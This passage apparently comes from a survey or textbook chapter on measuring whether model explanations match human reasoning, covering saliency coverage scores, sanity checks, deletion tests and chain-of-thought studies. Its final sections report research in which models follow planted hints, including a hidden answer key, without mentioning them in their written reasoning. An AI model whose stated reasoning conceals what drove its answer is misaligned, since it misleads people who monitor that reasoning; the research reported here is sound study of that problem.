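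Some predictions are counted as incorrect because of problems with the labels. Few people would insist on distinguishing a moped from a motor scooter, and another image showed whippets in a shopping cart, so either label would fit. The patterns help find such cases, because a high IoU on a prediction marked wrong often suggests that the label is worth checking.

The bottom row needs care because IoU can never be higher than either of the other scores. When the threshold in our example left 20 salient pixels, saliency coverage was 0.90 but IoU was only 0.18. If the model was right, this prediction would fit both "sufficient subset" and "sufficient context", even though 18 of the 20 pixels were on the dog. It's better to reserve the bottom row for predictions that also have low saliency coverage. There are no universal cut-offs for "high" and "low", so Boggust and colleagues recommend choosing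 them from the distribution of scores.

Most saliency methods also cannot show that a region of an image is "sufficient". A high score for the tyre means that the tyre mattered, but it doesn't show that the model would have recognised a tractor from the tyre alone. To test that, a researcher would have to hide the rest of the image and run the model again.

### What two users found

Boggust and colleagues tried the procedure with two people who had practical reasons to examine a model. One was the dermatologist who gave up on a skin cancer model within about half an hour. The model classified photographs of lesions as malignant or benign, with an average accuracy of 82.2% across the two classes. The human reference was an outline of each lesion, and LIME identified the salient patches. The researchers showed examples of the different patterns and asked open-ended questions, and the dermatologist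 chose what to look at next.

The human-aligned examples at first gave the dermatologist a favorable view of the model. When the model also relied on skin around the lesion, the dermatologist was more curious than worried, because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge and the model might have detected something that doctors miss. The outline was therefore an imperfect guide to what a good model should use. But the model also relied on artifacts that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions. The dermatologist said "I would discard the model" because there were so many of these cases, though a few would have been tolerable.

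The other participant had helped to develop SIS, a saliency method that looks for a small set of words sufficient for a model's prediction. In a 45-minute session, this researcher explored beer reviews in which annotators had marked the sentences about the beer's appearance. Most reviews had high saliency coverage, meaning that most of the words SIS picked were in those sentences. The researcher soon noticed that the model sometimes predicted a high score for appearance from the word "beautiful" alone, which could just as well describe a taste. In reviews with no overlap, the researcher also found incomplete or incorrect annotations that they had missed when reading an unsorted file during the original project.

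These sessions show that sorting by coverage scores can reveal real problems. They are weak evidence that sorting works better than the alternatives, because there were only two participants, the tool's developers took part in both sessions, and the only comparison with working without the tool was the SIS researcher's memory of the original project. Sorting also puts similar failures next to each other, which could make them seem more common than they are. A count of each pattern would have helped the dermatologist judge whether the model's reliance on artifacts was typical.

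The same scores can also be used on images that nobody has annotated. A user paints over part of a photograph, and the tool computes a heatmap for each of the 1,000 labels the model can predict. It then lists the labels whose heatmaps best match the painted area. When Boggust and colleagues painted a person's hat, the top three labels were "sombrero", "cowboy hat" and "bonnet". When they painted a hand, which wasn't one of the labels, the top three were "cleaver", "notebook" and "space bar", which suggests that the model had learned to associate hands with things people hold or touch. The tool lists a top three even when every label matches poorly, so the absolute scores matter too.

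### Scoring whole models

Looking at a few heatmaps is a bad way to learn how a model works in general. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) gives the example of a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" had a high saliency score of 0.48, but only 3.1% of the words in the dataset that were more positive than "memorable" scored that high. The heatmap for that review is therefore poor evidence that the model generally gives strongly positive words a lot of weight. About a third of common function words such as "the" and "of", which we might expect the model to ignore, had non-negligible scores.

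Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, therefore averaged scores over entire datasets:

$$\text{explanation alignment} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i,$$

where $A_i$ is either the IoU for image $i$ or its result in the pointing game, which is 1 if the most salient pixel lies in the human-marked region and 0 otherwise.

They began with models whose learned behaviour they already knew. They added a small coloured square to the corner of each image in a set of handwritten digits. The first model trained on images in which the colour matched the digit, so that every 0 had a red square and every 1 an orange one. The second trained on images with random colours. Both were at least 98% accurate on images with matching colours, but the first model's accuracy fell to 46.1% when the colours were random. The pointing game showed the difference between the models without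 using the random-colour images. The most salient pixel was on the digit in 69.9% of images for the second model but in only 4.8% for the first, for which it was in the square 93.7% of the time. The square covers about 3% of the image (5 by 5 pixels out of 28 by 28), so chance can't account for this.

In the next test, Bang and colleagues trained a model to detect smiles on photographs of celebrities in which nearly all the black-haired people were smiling and nearly all the blond people were not. It was 93.6% accurate on photographs with a similar imbalance and 66.2% on balanced ones. Its most salient pixel was in the mouth region 0% of the time, compared with 26.3% for a model trained on balanced data. They argue that a low score can reveal a bias even if nobody has thought of hair colour as a possible cause.

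Another of their experiments makes that argument less convincing. They trained three more models on balanced data, all with an accuracy of 92% or 93%, and compared each with several parts of the face. The figures below are the percentages of photographs in which the most salient pixel was in each region:

| Model | Mouth | Nose | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0% | 2.0% | 99.4% |
| B | 0.2% | 54.3% | 100.0% |
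| C | 39.0% | 29.8% | 99.9% |

Model B had almost the same score for the mouth as the biased model, even though it had not learned the hair shortcut from its training data. It may have detected smiles from changes around the nose. So researchers can use a low score to look for a shortcut without guessing what it is, but they have to list every legitimate way of doing the task, and they could easily leave one out. High scores can be uninformative too. The skin scores are close to 100% for all three models, probably because skin covers so much of the face, so they are of little use for telling the models apart.

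Bang and colleagues then scored 195 models on ImageNet. Average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with Vanilla Gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so a score of 0.2 could be among the best or worst depending on the saliency method. IoU and the pointing game ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. Transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, scored lower than convolutional networks. But Vanilla Gradients tends to highlight rectangular areas in transformers, so the gap may come from the shape of the heatmaps rather than what the models rely on.

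Some accurate models had low explanation alignment, and some well-aligned models were inaccurate. A model could rely only on the apple in an image and still misclassify it if it had learned that all apples are red. Explanation alignment also did not predict how well models learned new image categories from one example each. This result counts against the hope that relying on the same pixels as people will make a model generalise as they do. However, the new images were small and usually contained a single object, so there was little background to mislead a model.

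Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023), in *Shared Interest...Sometimes*, tested more directly how the saliency method affects comparisons between models. They compared two convolutional networks and two transformers on 100 ImageNet photographs, five from each of 20 categories. The human reference combined several people's marks on each photograph. They used both Grad-CAM and XRAI, a method that scores whole regions. The average IoU was:

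| Model | Type | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | Transformer | 0.264 | 0.079 |
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 0.216 | 0.197 |
| EfficientNet B6 | Convolutional | 0.189 | 0.221 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.101 | 0.082 |

Swin-T matched people best with Grad-CAM and worst with XRAI. Its score was higher than EfficientNet's with Grad-CAM and lower with XRAI, and both differences were statistically significant, so the reversal is unlikely to be noise. Morrison and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks match people better than transformers do with XRAI and worse with Grad-CAM. When the scores are averaged by model type, only the XRAI claim holds. With Grad-CAM, the convolutional networks averaged 0.203 and the transformers 0.183, because CaiT scored so low. The study covers only four models, and its Grad-CAM results depend on which layer of each model the researchers used.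 Still, a researcher who used only one of the two saliency methods could have confidently picked the wrong model as most like people.

### Comparisons with where people look

Much of the recent work on images uses eye tracking, which records where a person's gaze rests. This avoids asking people to explain themselves, but people also look at things that don't affect their decision. For the model, researchers often use attention instead of a saliency method. Attention is the set of weights a transformer uses to combine information from different image patches.

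Gaze data consist of scattered points rather than a region, so these studies tend to use other scores. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) uses five such scores to compare transformers with people. One is the correlation between the model's map and the human one. Another, normalised scanpath saliency, rescales the model's map to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked. A score of 1 means that the map's values at those points averaged one standard deviation above its overall mean, while a random map would score 0.

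*Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Claude on 33 images. All four did better than chance, defined as a map unrelated to where people looked. But people tend to look towards the middle of a picture, so a map that favours the middle could pass this test whatever the image contains. The ranking depended on the measure. Gemini Pro was good at finding the places where people looked, but GPT-4o came closest to matching how their attention was spread across the image.

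*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) has a better design because it reports scores both before and after removing the bias towards the centre. It also gives results as a percentage of a noise ceiling, which is based on how well the average gaze map of a random half of the participants predicted that of the other half.

Other researchers train models to match human gaze, much as Fel and colleagues' neural harmonizer trains them to match ClickMe maps. *Gaze-VLM* (2025) measured what share of the ten patches a model attended to most were in areas where people had looked. The share was 42% for an ordinary model and 68% for one trained to match gaze. The increase shows that the training worked on new images. It's much weaker evidence that the model's reasoning became more human, because the training targeted what the score measures.

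### Comparing words and stated reasons

The coverage scores work the same way for text, with words in place of pixels. But annotators don't always agree on which words matter. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, of 0.84 for film reviews, 0.64 for whether a sentence is grammatical, and 0.46 for hate speech. Film reviews often contain a word like "excellent" that decides the label. The two higher figures may be too high, because the annotators were checking words that a language model had already selected, which could have nudged them towards the same answer. Low agreement lowers the noise ceiling. When a researcher combines several annotators' highlights, the human reference also depends on whether a word needs one vote or a majority to be included.

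Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) started from written explanations instead, in *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?* Their models classified whether the second of two passages followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The data came from a project in which people wrote examples to fool a model. When they succeeded, they explained why their label was right and why they thought the model had failed.

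Suppose the passages are "The concert was moved from Friday to Sunday" and "The concert is on Friday", and the explanation is "The concert moved to Sunday, but the model saw Friday in both sentences." Prasad and colleagues had three ways to turn such an explanation into importance scores for the words of the passages:

- The hard score is 1 for any word that also appears in the explanation, apart from function words such as "the", and 0 for the rest. Here it picks out "concert", "moved", "Friday" and "Sunday".
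- The soft score comes from a second model that reads the passages together with the explanation. It can give credit to a word even if the explanation uses a synonym.
- The expert score is the share of three experts who thought that the writer of the explanation considered the word important.

To measure what the model relied on, they used Integrated Gradients, a saliency method that adds up the effect of each word as the input changes step by step from a neutral starting point to the real text. They then correlated these scores with the human ones. Because some words and positions may score highly in any sentence, they also computed the correlation with an explanation written for a different example, and subtracted it:

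$$\Delta A = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\operatorname{arctanh}(r_i) - \operatorname{arctanh}(r_i')\right]\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the correlation for example $i$ with its own explanation, and $r_i'$ is the correlation with the mismatched one. The function arctanh stretches the correlation scale so that correlations can be averaged more reliably, and tanh converts the result back. A score of 0 means the right explanation matched the model no better than a random one. Comparing with mismatched explanations is the text equivalent of shuffling the human references for photographs.

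The team tested eight models, all of them tiny by today's standards. Six were transformers, in smaller "base" and larger "large" versions. The others were a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, and a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. The alignment scores below are for 60 examples that all the models got wrong, and accuracy is for the full test collection:

| Model | Hard | Soft | Expert | Accuracy |
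|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 48.0% |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 52.3% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.31 | 50.5% |
| BERT-large | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 49.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.21 | 55.4% |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 58.1% |
| Recurrent network | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 40.0% |
| Bag of words | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 35.8% |

BERT-base scored highest on all three measures, and each base model beat its larger counterpart. On these examples, accuracy didn't predict alignment once the team left out the bag-of-words model, which was poor at both. Three pairs are too few to establish that larger models generally reason less like people, and simpler models can also score worse, as the recurrent network and bag-of-words model did.

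The automatic scores were rough substitutes for the experts' scores. Across words, the hard score correlated with the expert score at 0.24 and the soft score at 0.14. The experts were three of the paper's authors, judging what someone else had meant. More importantly, the explanations describe what people expected a model to rely on, and partly why they expected it to fail. In the concert example, a person working out the day of the concert would rely on "moved" and "Sunday", while "Friday" is in the explanation mainly because it might mislead a model. A high score therefore means that a model behaves as people predict, which is useful to know but doesn't show that it reasons as they do.

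With current language models, researchers can also compare reasons directly instead of comparing individual words. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, collected verdicts and reasons on 500 moral questions from people and from a range of leading and openly available models. The models often gave the same verdict as the majority of people, but even then they differed from people in how often they appealed to considerations such as harm, respect, justice and keeping promises.

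Stated reasons can capture considerations that no single word expresses, though a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its verdict. If they are accurate, differences between a person's reasons and a model's can lead to different verdicts on cases outside the test. Suppose both condemn someone for cancelling a visit to a friend, the person because it breaks a promise and the model because it hurts the friend. If the friend had secretly hoped for an evening alone, the person would probably still condemn the cancellation, but the model probably wouldn't.

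## Checking that an explanation reports what the model did

Every coverage score depends on a saliency map, which may be inaccurate. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reports what drove the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. A map's overlap with the parts people marked measures its plausibility, and is evidence about how the model reasons only once researchers have checked that the map is faithful.

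For the model that diagnoses a collapsed lung by detecting the chest drain, a faithful heatmap would highlight the drain. A radiologist would mark the edge of the lung, so the overlap would be close to zero, which is the right result for a model that takes a shortcut. But if the saliency method highlights any sharp line, whether or not the model uses it, it would also highlight the edge of the lung. The overlap would then be high, and the model would seem to read X-rays as a radiologist does.

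Choosing the saliency method whose heatmaps best match the regions people mark would therefore be a mistake. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that even a faithful heatmap scores badly if the classifier uses an object's surroundings. In *Saliency Cards* (2022), Boggust, Suresh and colleagues accept human marks as a test of a saliency method only for models already known to rely on the marked features. For any other model, researchers have to check the explanation against the model itself.

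### Randomising the model

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If we replace them with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise anything, so a heatmap that shows what the network relied on should change.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced this test. The team randomised the weights of several image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the new heatmaps with the originals. Heatmaps from Vanilla Gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of Vanilla Gradients that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using any model. In a second test, the team shuffled the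 training labels so that a network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a viewer could easily have mistaken that heatmap for a sensible explanation.

Integrated Gradients had mixed results. After the team randomised several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, were scrambled. The method multiplies a gradient by the pixel's own value (measured from a neutral baseline), so the image remains visible in the heatmap whatever the gradient is. With the signs removed, the heatmaps of trained and randomised networks remained similar. Prasad and colleagues also removed the signs when they used Integrated Gradients to compare language models with people's written explanations. The results for images may not apply to text, but a network with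 random weights would have been a useful extra baseline for their scores.

Some recent methods still fail the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that heatmaps from one of its own methods, SplitLRP, had a similarity of about 0.99 or 1.00 to the originals after the last three layers of a network were randomised. SEAMS, from *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), did much better, with an average IoU of only 0.042 between the regions it selected before and after randomisation. However, that test made a bigger change by randomising the whole network.

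The result can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. A common choice is cosine similarity, which treats two lists of scores as arrows and measures how nearly they point the same way:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

Suppose one heatmap gives three patches the scores 9, 10 and 11, and another gives them 11, 10 and 9. The rankings are exactly reversed, but the cosine is 298/302, or 0.99, because all the scores are positive and about the same size. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) contains a real case. After randomisation, the most important tenth of patches in one type of heatmap had an overlap of 0.109 with the original, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine was still 0.963, so judged by cosine alone, the heatmap would seem to clearly fail the test.

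*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that passing the test isn't enough either. A method that turned a network's weights into meaningless speckles would pass easily.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Feature salience*, using models that had learned different things. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. In the second, it appeared on half of the photographs of each animal, and in the third there was no watermark. The network trained on the first version learned to use the watermark as a shortcut. Its chance of ranking a random dog above a random cat was 0.92 on photographs with the same imbalance and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

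A faithful saliency method should therefore have given the watermark more importance in the first network than in the other two. But all five methods tested, including Integrated Gradients, highlighted the watermark in all three networks. The importance they gave that area depended much more on whether the test photograph had a watermark, which explained more than 45% of the variation, than on whether the watermark had been informative in training, which explained at most 3%.

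The watermark may deserve some of the importance the heatmaps give it. The network that had never seen a watermark in training did slightly worse on photographs that had one, so the watermark did affect its output. But that doesn't explain why the network with a strong shortcut got nearly the same heatmaps as networks without it. Someone who examined only the network with the shortcut would have credited the saliency method with finding it, even though the heatmap would have looked much the same without a shortcut.

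Other methods may do better. In Bang and colleagues' experiment with coloured squares, heatmaps clearly separated the model that used the squares from the one that didn't. The safest approach is to plant a shortcut in a similar model and check that the saliency method can distinguish it from a model without the shortcut.

### Removing what the explanation marks

A more direct check is the deletion test, in which researchers remove the features that an explanation marks as important, starting with the most important, and record the model's confidence after each removal. If the explanation is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. In the insertion test, researchers start with an empty image and add features in the same order. Confidence should then rise quickly if the explanation is faithful.

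For text, two standard measures use a single set of important words, $R$. If $s(x)$ is the model's confidence in its answer for the full text, then

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(\text{only } R)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(\text{without } R).$$

Low sufficiency is good, because it means that the chosen words are enough for the answer. High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the answer depends on them. Suppose that a model is 90% confident that "Superb acting rescues a dull plot" is a positive review, and that two explanations each choose one word:

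| Chosen word | Confidence with only this word | Confidence without this word | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superb | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Rescues | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

"Superb" is the more faithful explanation when measured by sufficiency, but "rescues" is when measured by comprehensiveness. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show that any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity, can disagree in this way. Infidelity checks whether importance scores predict how much the output changes. They argue that none of the three is the true measure of faithfulness, and that researchers have to justify their choice by what the explanation claims and what people will use it for. For example, lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants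 the principal reasons for the decision, which narrows the choice of measure but doesn't settle it. Sufficiency is often the better match for comparisons with human highlights, because annotators usually pick words that are enough to justify the label.

Images add another problem because researchers can't simply remove a pixel and have to replace it with something, such as black, noise or a blur. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 photographs and found that the methods' ranking in the deletion test depended heavily on the replacement.

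They also proved that which method does best depends on how the pixels are changed, even in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Setting a pixel to zero removes its weight times its value from the output, so methods that rank pixels by this product do best. Adding random noise instead changes the output by the weight times the noise, whatever the pixel's value, so methods that rank pixels by weight alone do best.

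The ranking in the insertion test was more stable because of a flaw in the test. About 80% of the score came from images unlike anything the model had seen in training, so the test mostly rewarded methods that quickly made the image look normal again.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, show how much this matters in medicine. Their model sorted breast MRI scans into malignant, benign and lesion-free, with an accuracy of 57%. In an example of a malignant case, every saliency method designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion, so all of them looked plausible. The deletion scores below are the model's average confidence as patches disappear, so lower is better:

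| Replacement | Random order | HiResCAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.358 | 0.346 | 0.347 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.383 | 0.342 | 0.332 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.388 | 0.327 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.417 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

Attention masking makes the transformer skip a patch, so nothing has to replace it. With masking, all three saliency methods clearly beat a random order, and HiResCAM was clearly worse than the other two. With black patches, the differences almost vanished, probably because the scans looked so strange that the model lost confidence whichever patches were missing. Poolpol and colleagues conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement. In their data, however, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout ranked in the top two every time, and the gaps between them were small. The replacement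 had more effect on whether the test could detect a difference at all than on the ranking.

### When saliency methods disagree

People may trust saliency methods when several of them highlight the same features, but when the methods disagree, someone has to choose between them. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often run into disagreements. One described a rejected loan application for which a bankruptcy contributed to the rejection according to one explanation and weighed against it according to another.

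Krishna and colleagues used the interviews to define six measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement counts only the shared features that are in the same position in both. If one explanation lists income, debt and age, and another lists debt, income and postcode, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0.

They then compared six saliency methods. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both score patches, shared 95% of their top features. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Like coverage scores, these measures need to be compared with a chance level. In one dataset about criminal defendants, the team compared the top five of seven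 features. Any two lists of five must share at least three features, so feature agreement could not fall below 0.60, and random lists would average 0.71.

In a follow-up study, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide.

Two explanations can disagree and both be right. If a model is already certain that a picture shows a dog, the slight changes whose effect Vanilla Gradients measures may make no difference to its output, while hiding the dog's head, as LIME does, makes a large one. Agreement doesn't mean that explanations are right either, since all five methods in Clark and colleagues' experiment highlighted the watermark. When two methods rank models differently by how human they seem, as Grad-CAM and XRAI did for Morrison and colleagues,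 a researcher should run the randomisation and deletion tests on those models, and publish both rankings if the tests don't show which method to trust.

### Choosing a method with Saliency Cards

Boggust and colleagues suggest documenting each saliency method on a standard card. They reviewed 25 papers that introduced methods and 33 evaluations, and chose ten attributes:

| Group | Attribute | Question |
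|---|---|---|
| Methodology | Determinism | Is the map the same every time? |
| | Hyperparameter dependence | How much do the user's settings matter? |
| | Model agnosticism | Does the method work without access to the model's internals? |
| | Computational efficiency | How much computing does a map take? |
| | Semantic directness | How easy is it to explain what the scores mean? |
| Sensitivity | Input sensitivity | Does the map respond to changes in the input that affect the output, and only to those? |
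| | Label sensitivity | Does the map change for a different label? |
| | Model sensitivity | Does the map change for a different model? |
| Perceptibility | Minimality | Does the map leave out unnecessary features? |
| | Perceptual correspondence | Does what people see match the scores? |

The cards split faithfulness into the three kinds of sensitivity, because a method can do well on one and badly on another. They don't give a total score, because people need different things. Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine people, including a computational biologist who wanted minimal maps because colleagues had to check long protein sequences by hand. A developer of saliency methods wanted the opposite, to avoid missing a feature the model shouldn't be using.

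Integrated Gradients often uses black as its neutral baseline, and it gives any pixel that matches the baseline an importance score of zero. In an X-ray, black pixels may show a fracture. If a software vendor leaves the baseline at black, the explanation would mark those pixels as unimportant.

Model sensitivity is probably the most important attribute for comparisons with people. Without it, a model that reasons like a doctor and one that detects chest drains could get the same score. Label sensitivity comes next, because a person's marks usually justify one particular answer.

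All eight participants who had used saliency methods said they had chosen them for their popularity. With the cards, they could choose, in a few minutes, a method that suited their priorities. The interviews didn't test whether these choices led to better conclusions about a model. Testing that would have required participants to use the methods on a model whose behaviour the researchers already knew.

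### Comparing written reasoning with human reasoning

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. They have compared it with human reasoning in several ways without knowing whether it is faithful to what the model did.

The most literal way to compare a model's reasoning with a person's is to match their steps. Suppose a person works out 17 × 24 by adding 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 to get 408, while a model writes 17 × 25 = 425 and subtracts 17 to get 408. Only the answers match. A low score shows that the two methods differ, but another person might well have used the model's method, so step matching needs solutions from many people.

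A more flexible method is to sort the steps in human and model reasoning into general types, such as setting a goal or checking a result. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) defines 28 such types, drawn from cognitive science. It applies them to about 192,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models and to 1,346 records of people thinking aloud while solving a problem. The people worked on 30 problems that the models also solved.

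The models used nearly all of the elements that people used, but at different times. They usually began building a solution before working out what the problem involved, while successful reasoning by both people and models tended to identify the relevant facts and constraints first. On loosely defined problems, models monitored their own progress less than people did. People's reasoning became incoherent when they were getting a problem wrong, and they commented more on what they did or didn't know. The models' wrong reasoning stayed coherent, so a reader would have found it harder to spot.

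When Li and colleagues instructed models to follow the order of steps typical of successful solutions, the strongest models improved by 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems, but weaker models got worse. The scheme therefore identifies something that affects performance, at least in strong models, but it's less clear that the scheme measures how people and models think. Speech and text are different kinds of record, and a model may write coherently because it learned from polished text. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) avoids that claim and uses human cognitive processes only as templates for describing what models write.

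The comparison also depends on which model text is used. Many recent models produce a long "thinking" text and then a shorter solution for the user. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted the steps in both with a scheme that teachers use to classify mental work. Evaluation made up 18.8% of steps in the thinking text but only 5.4% in the solution, where nearly three quarters of steps were remembering or applying. Someone who compared the solutions with human think-aloud records would wrongly conclude that models rarely evaluate their work, because the solutions leave out most of the evaluation. Researchers should compare think-aloud records with thinking text, and finished human solutions with finished model solutions.

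### What a similarity of 0.99 can distinguish

Researchers can also compare the embeddings of explanations instead of coding them. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) did this in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* after training models on human explanations. They gave 303 people ten situations in which a rule seemed too strict, each with six degrees of severity. In one, a friend needs flour for a birthday cake and doesn't want to pay more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs $10.01. Of the people who saw this version, 92.3% would have bought the flour. Models without extra training almost always followed the rule.

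The team then trained GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on people's answers, with or without their explanations. The table gives the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points:

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues converted each explanation into an embedding and averaged the embeddings for each situation, separately for people and models. After training, the cosine similarity between the two averages was between 0.99 and 1 in every situation, which they take as confirmation that training brought the models' explanations closer to people's. But the models' decisions still differed from people's by 15.9 or 21.9 points, so explanations can score as nearly identical even when decisions are quite different.

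To see how this can happen, suppose an embedding has only three numbers, for the topic, reasons to buy and reasons to refuse. Every explanation is about flour, so a typical reason to buy is (10, 1, 0) and a typical reason to refuse is (10, 0, 1). If 92% of people buy, the average embedding of people's explanations is (10, 0.92, 0.08). For a model that always refuses, the average is (10, 0, 1). The cosine similarity between the two averages is 0.99, even though the model and most people disagree.

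Real embeddings are more complicated, and the similarity rose with training, so it must have reflected some change, possibly one largely of style. The human responses averaged just over 18 words, and the trained models learned to write short remarks such as "It's only a penny more". Averaging also hides differences between people's reasons. If half the people give one reason and half give another, a model that always gives a vague mixture of the two can match their average perfectly.

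Three comparisons would make the score more informative. The similarity between two random halves of the human explanations would give a ceiling, and the similarity between human explanations for different situations would give a chance level. The most useful comparison would be between the explanations of people who said yes and those of people who said no. If that similarity is also 0.99, the score doesn't distinguish reasons for yes from reasons for no.

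The models' decisions in situations they hadn't trained on are better evidence that they learned something general. The gap in those situations was 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini. Even this doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. The models wrote "yes" or "no" before the reasons, so the written reasons can't have influenced the answer.

### Whether written reasoning mentions what changed the answer

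Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful by changing the input in a way that changes the answer, then checking whether the change is mentioned in the chain of thought. Usually they add a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch and should be mentioned in a faithful chain of thought.

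A 2025 Anthropic study tested how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the rate was as low as 25% for some types of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeats the design with six types, including an answer key hidden in the question's metadata and a claim that someone obtained the answer without permission. All six point to the same wrong answer, so a more tempting wrong answer can't explain differences between the types. The hints are more explicit than Anthropic's, which may make models follow and mention them more often, so the two studies' rates aren't directly comparable.

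Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran the hint test on three small models, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and gemma-3-4b. The test classified at least 80% of the chains of thought as unfaithful for every model, dataset and type of hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the test is too harsh, because a model performs a vast number of steps simultaneously and any readable text has to leave most of them out, so a text that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false.

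They took texts that had failed the hint test and replaced them with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so the texts had contributed to those answers. They also trained models to forget individual reasoning steps. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the texts they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it. This standard is lenient, since a text needs only one such step to pass.

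Next, they had the models answer each question many times. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts from gemma mentioned it was close to 0.9. That sounds high, but if each text had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance for 16 texts would already be

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89.$$

A user normally sees one text rather than 16. Extra attempts made little difference when the hints were in metadata or visual marks. This result fits unfaithfulness better than a lack of space in the explanation.

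Part of this dispute is about what "faithful" means. Zaman and Srivastava show that a text can help produce an answer without mentioning the hint, and that a hint can act through the text by changing what the model writes. The omission is a problem for a comparison with human reasoning either way. If a model picks an answer because of the professor and writes a paragraph of chemistry, the paragraph may closely match a chemist's reasoning but leave out the model's main reason.

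Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that researchers shouldn't treat a model's chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks, but they recommend keeping it for communication and for monitoring models. If a model writes that it will go with the professor's answer, that is worth investigating, but if it doesn't mention the professor, that is only weak evidence that it ignored the answer. Researchers comparing a model's reasoning with people's can delete or alter each step, check whether the answer changes, and give more weight to the steps that affect it.

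## Comparing which items the model and people place close together

Saliency maps and written reasons explain one decision at a time, while representation-based methods cover a whole collection of items. In the simplest of these methods, researchers pick an item, such as a dog, and check whether the model and people place the same items close to it.

### Comparing lists of neighbours

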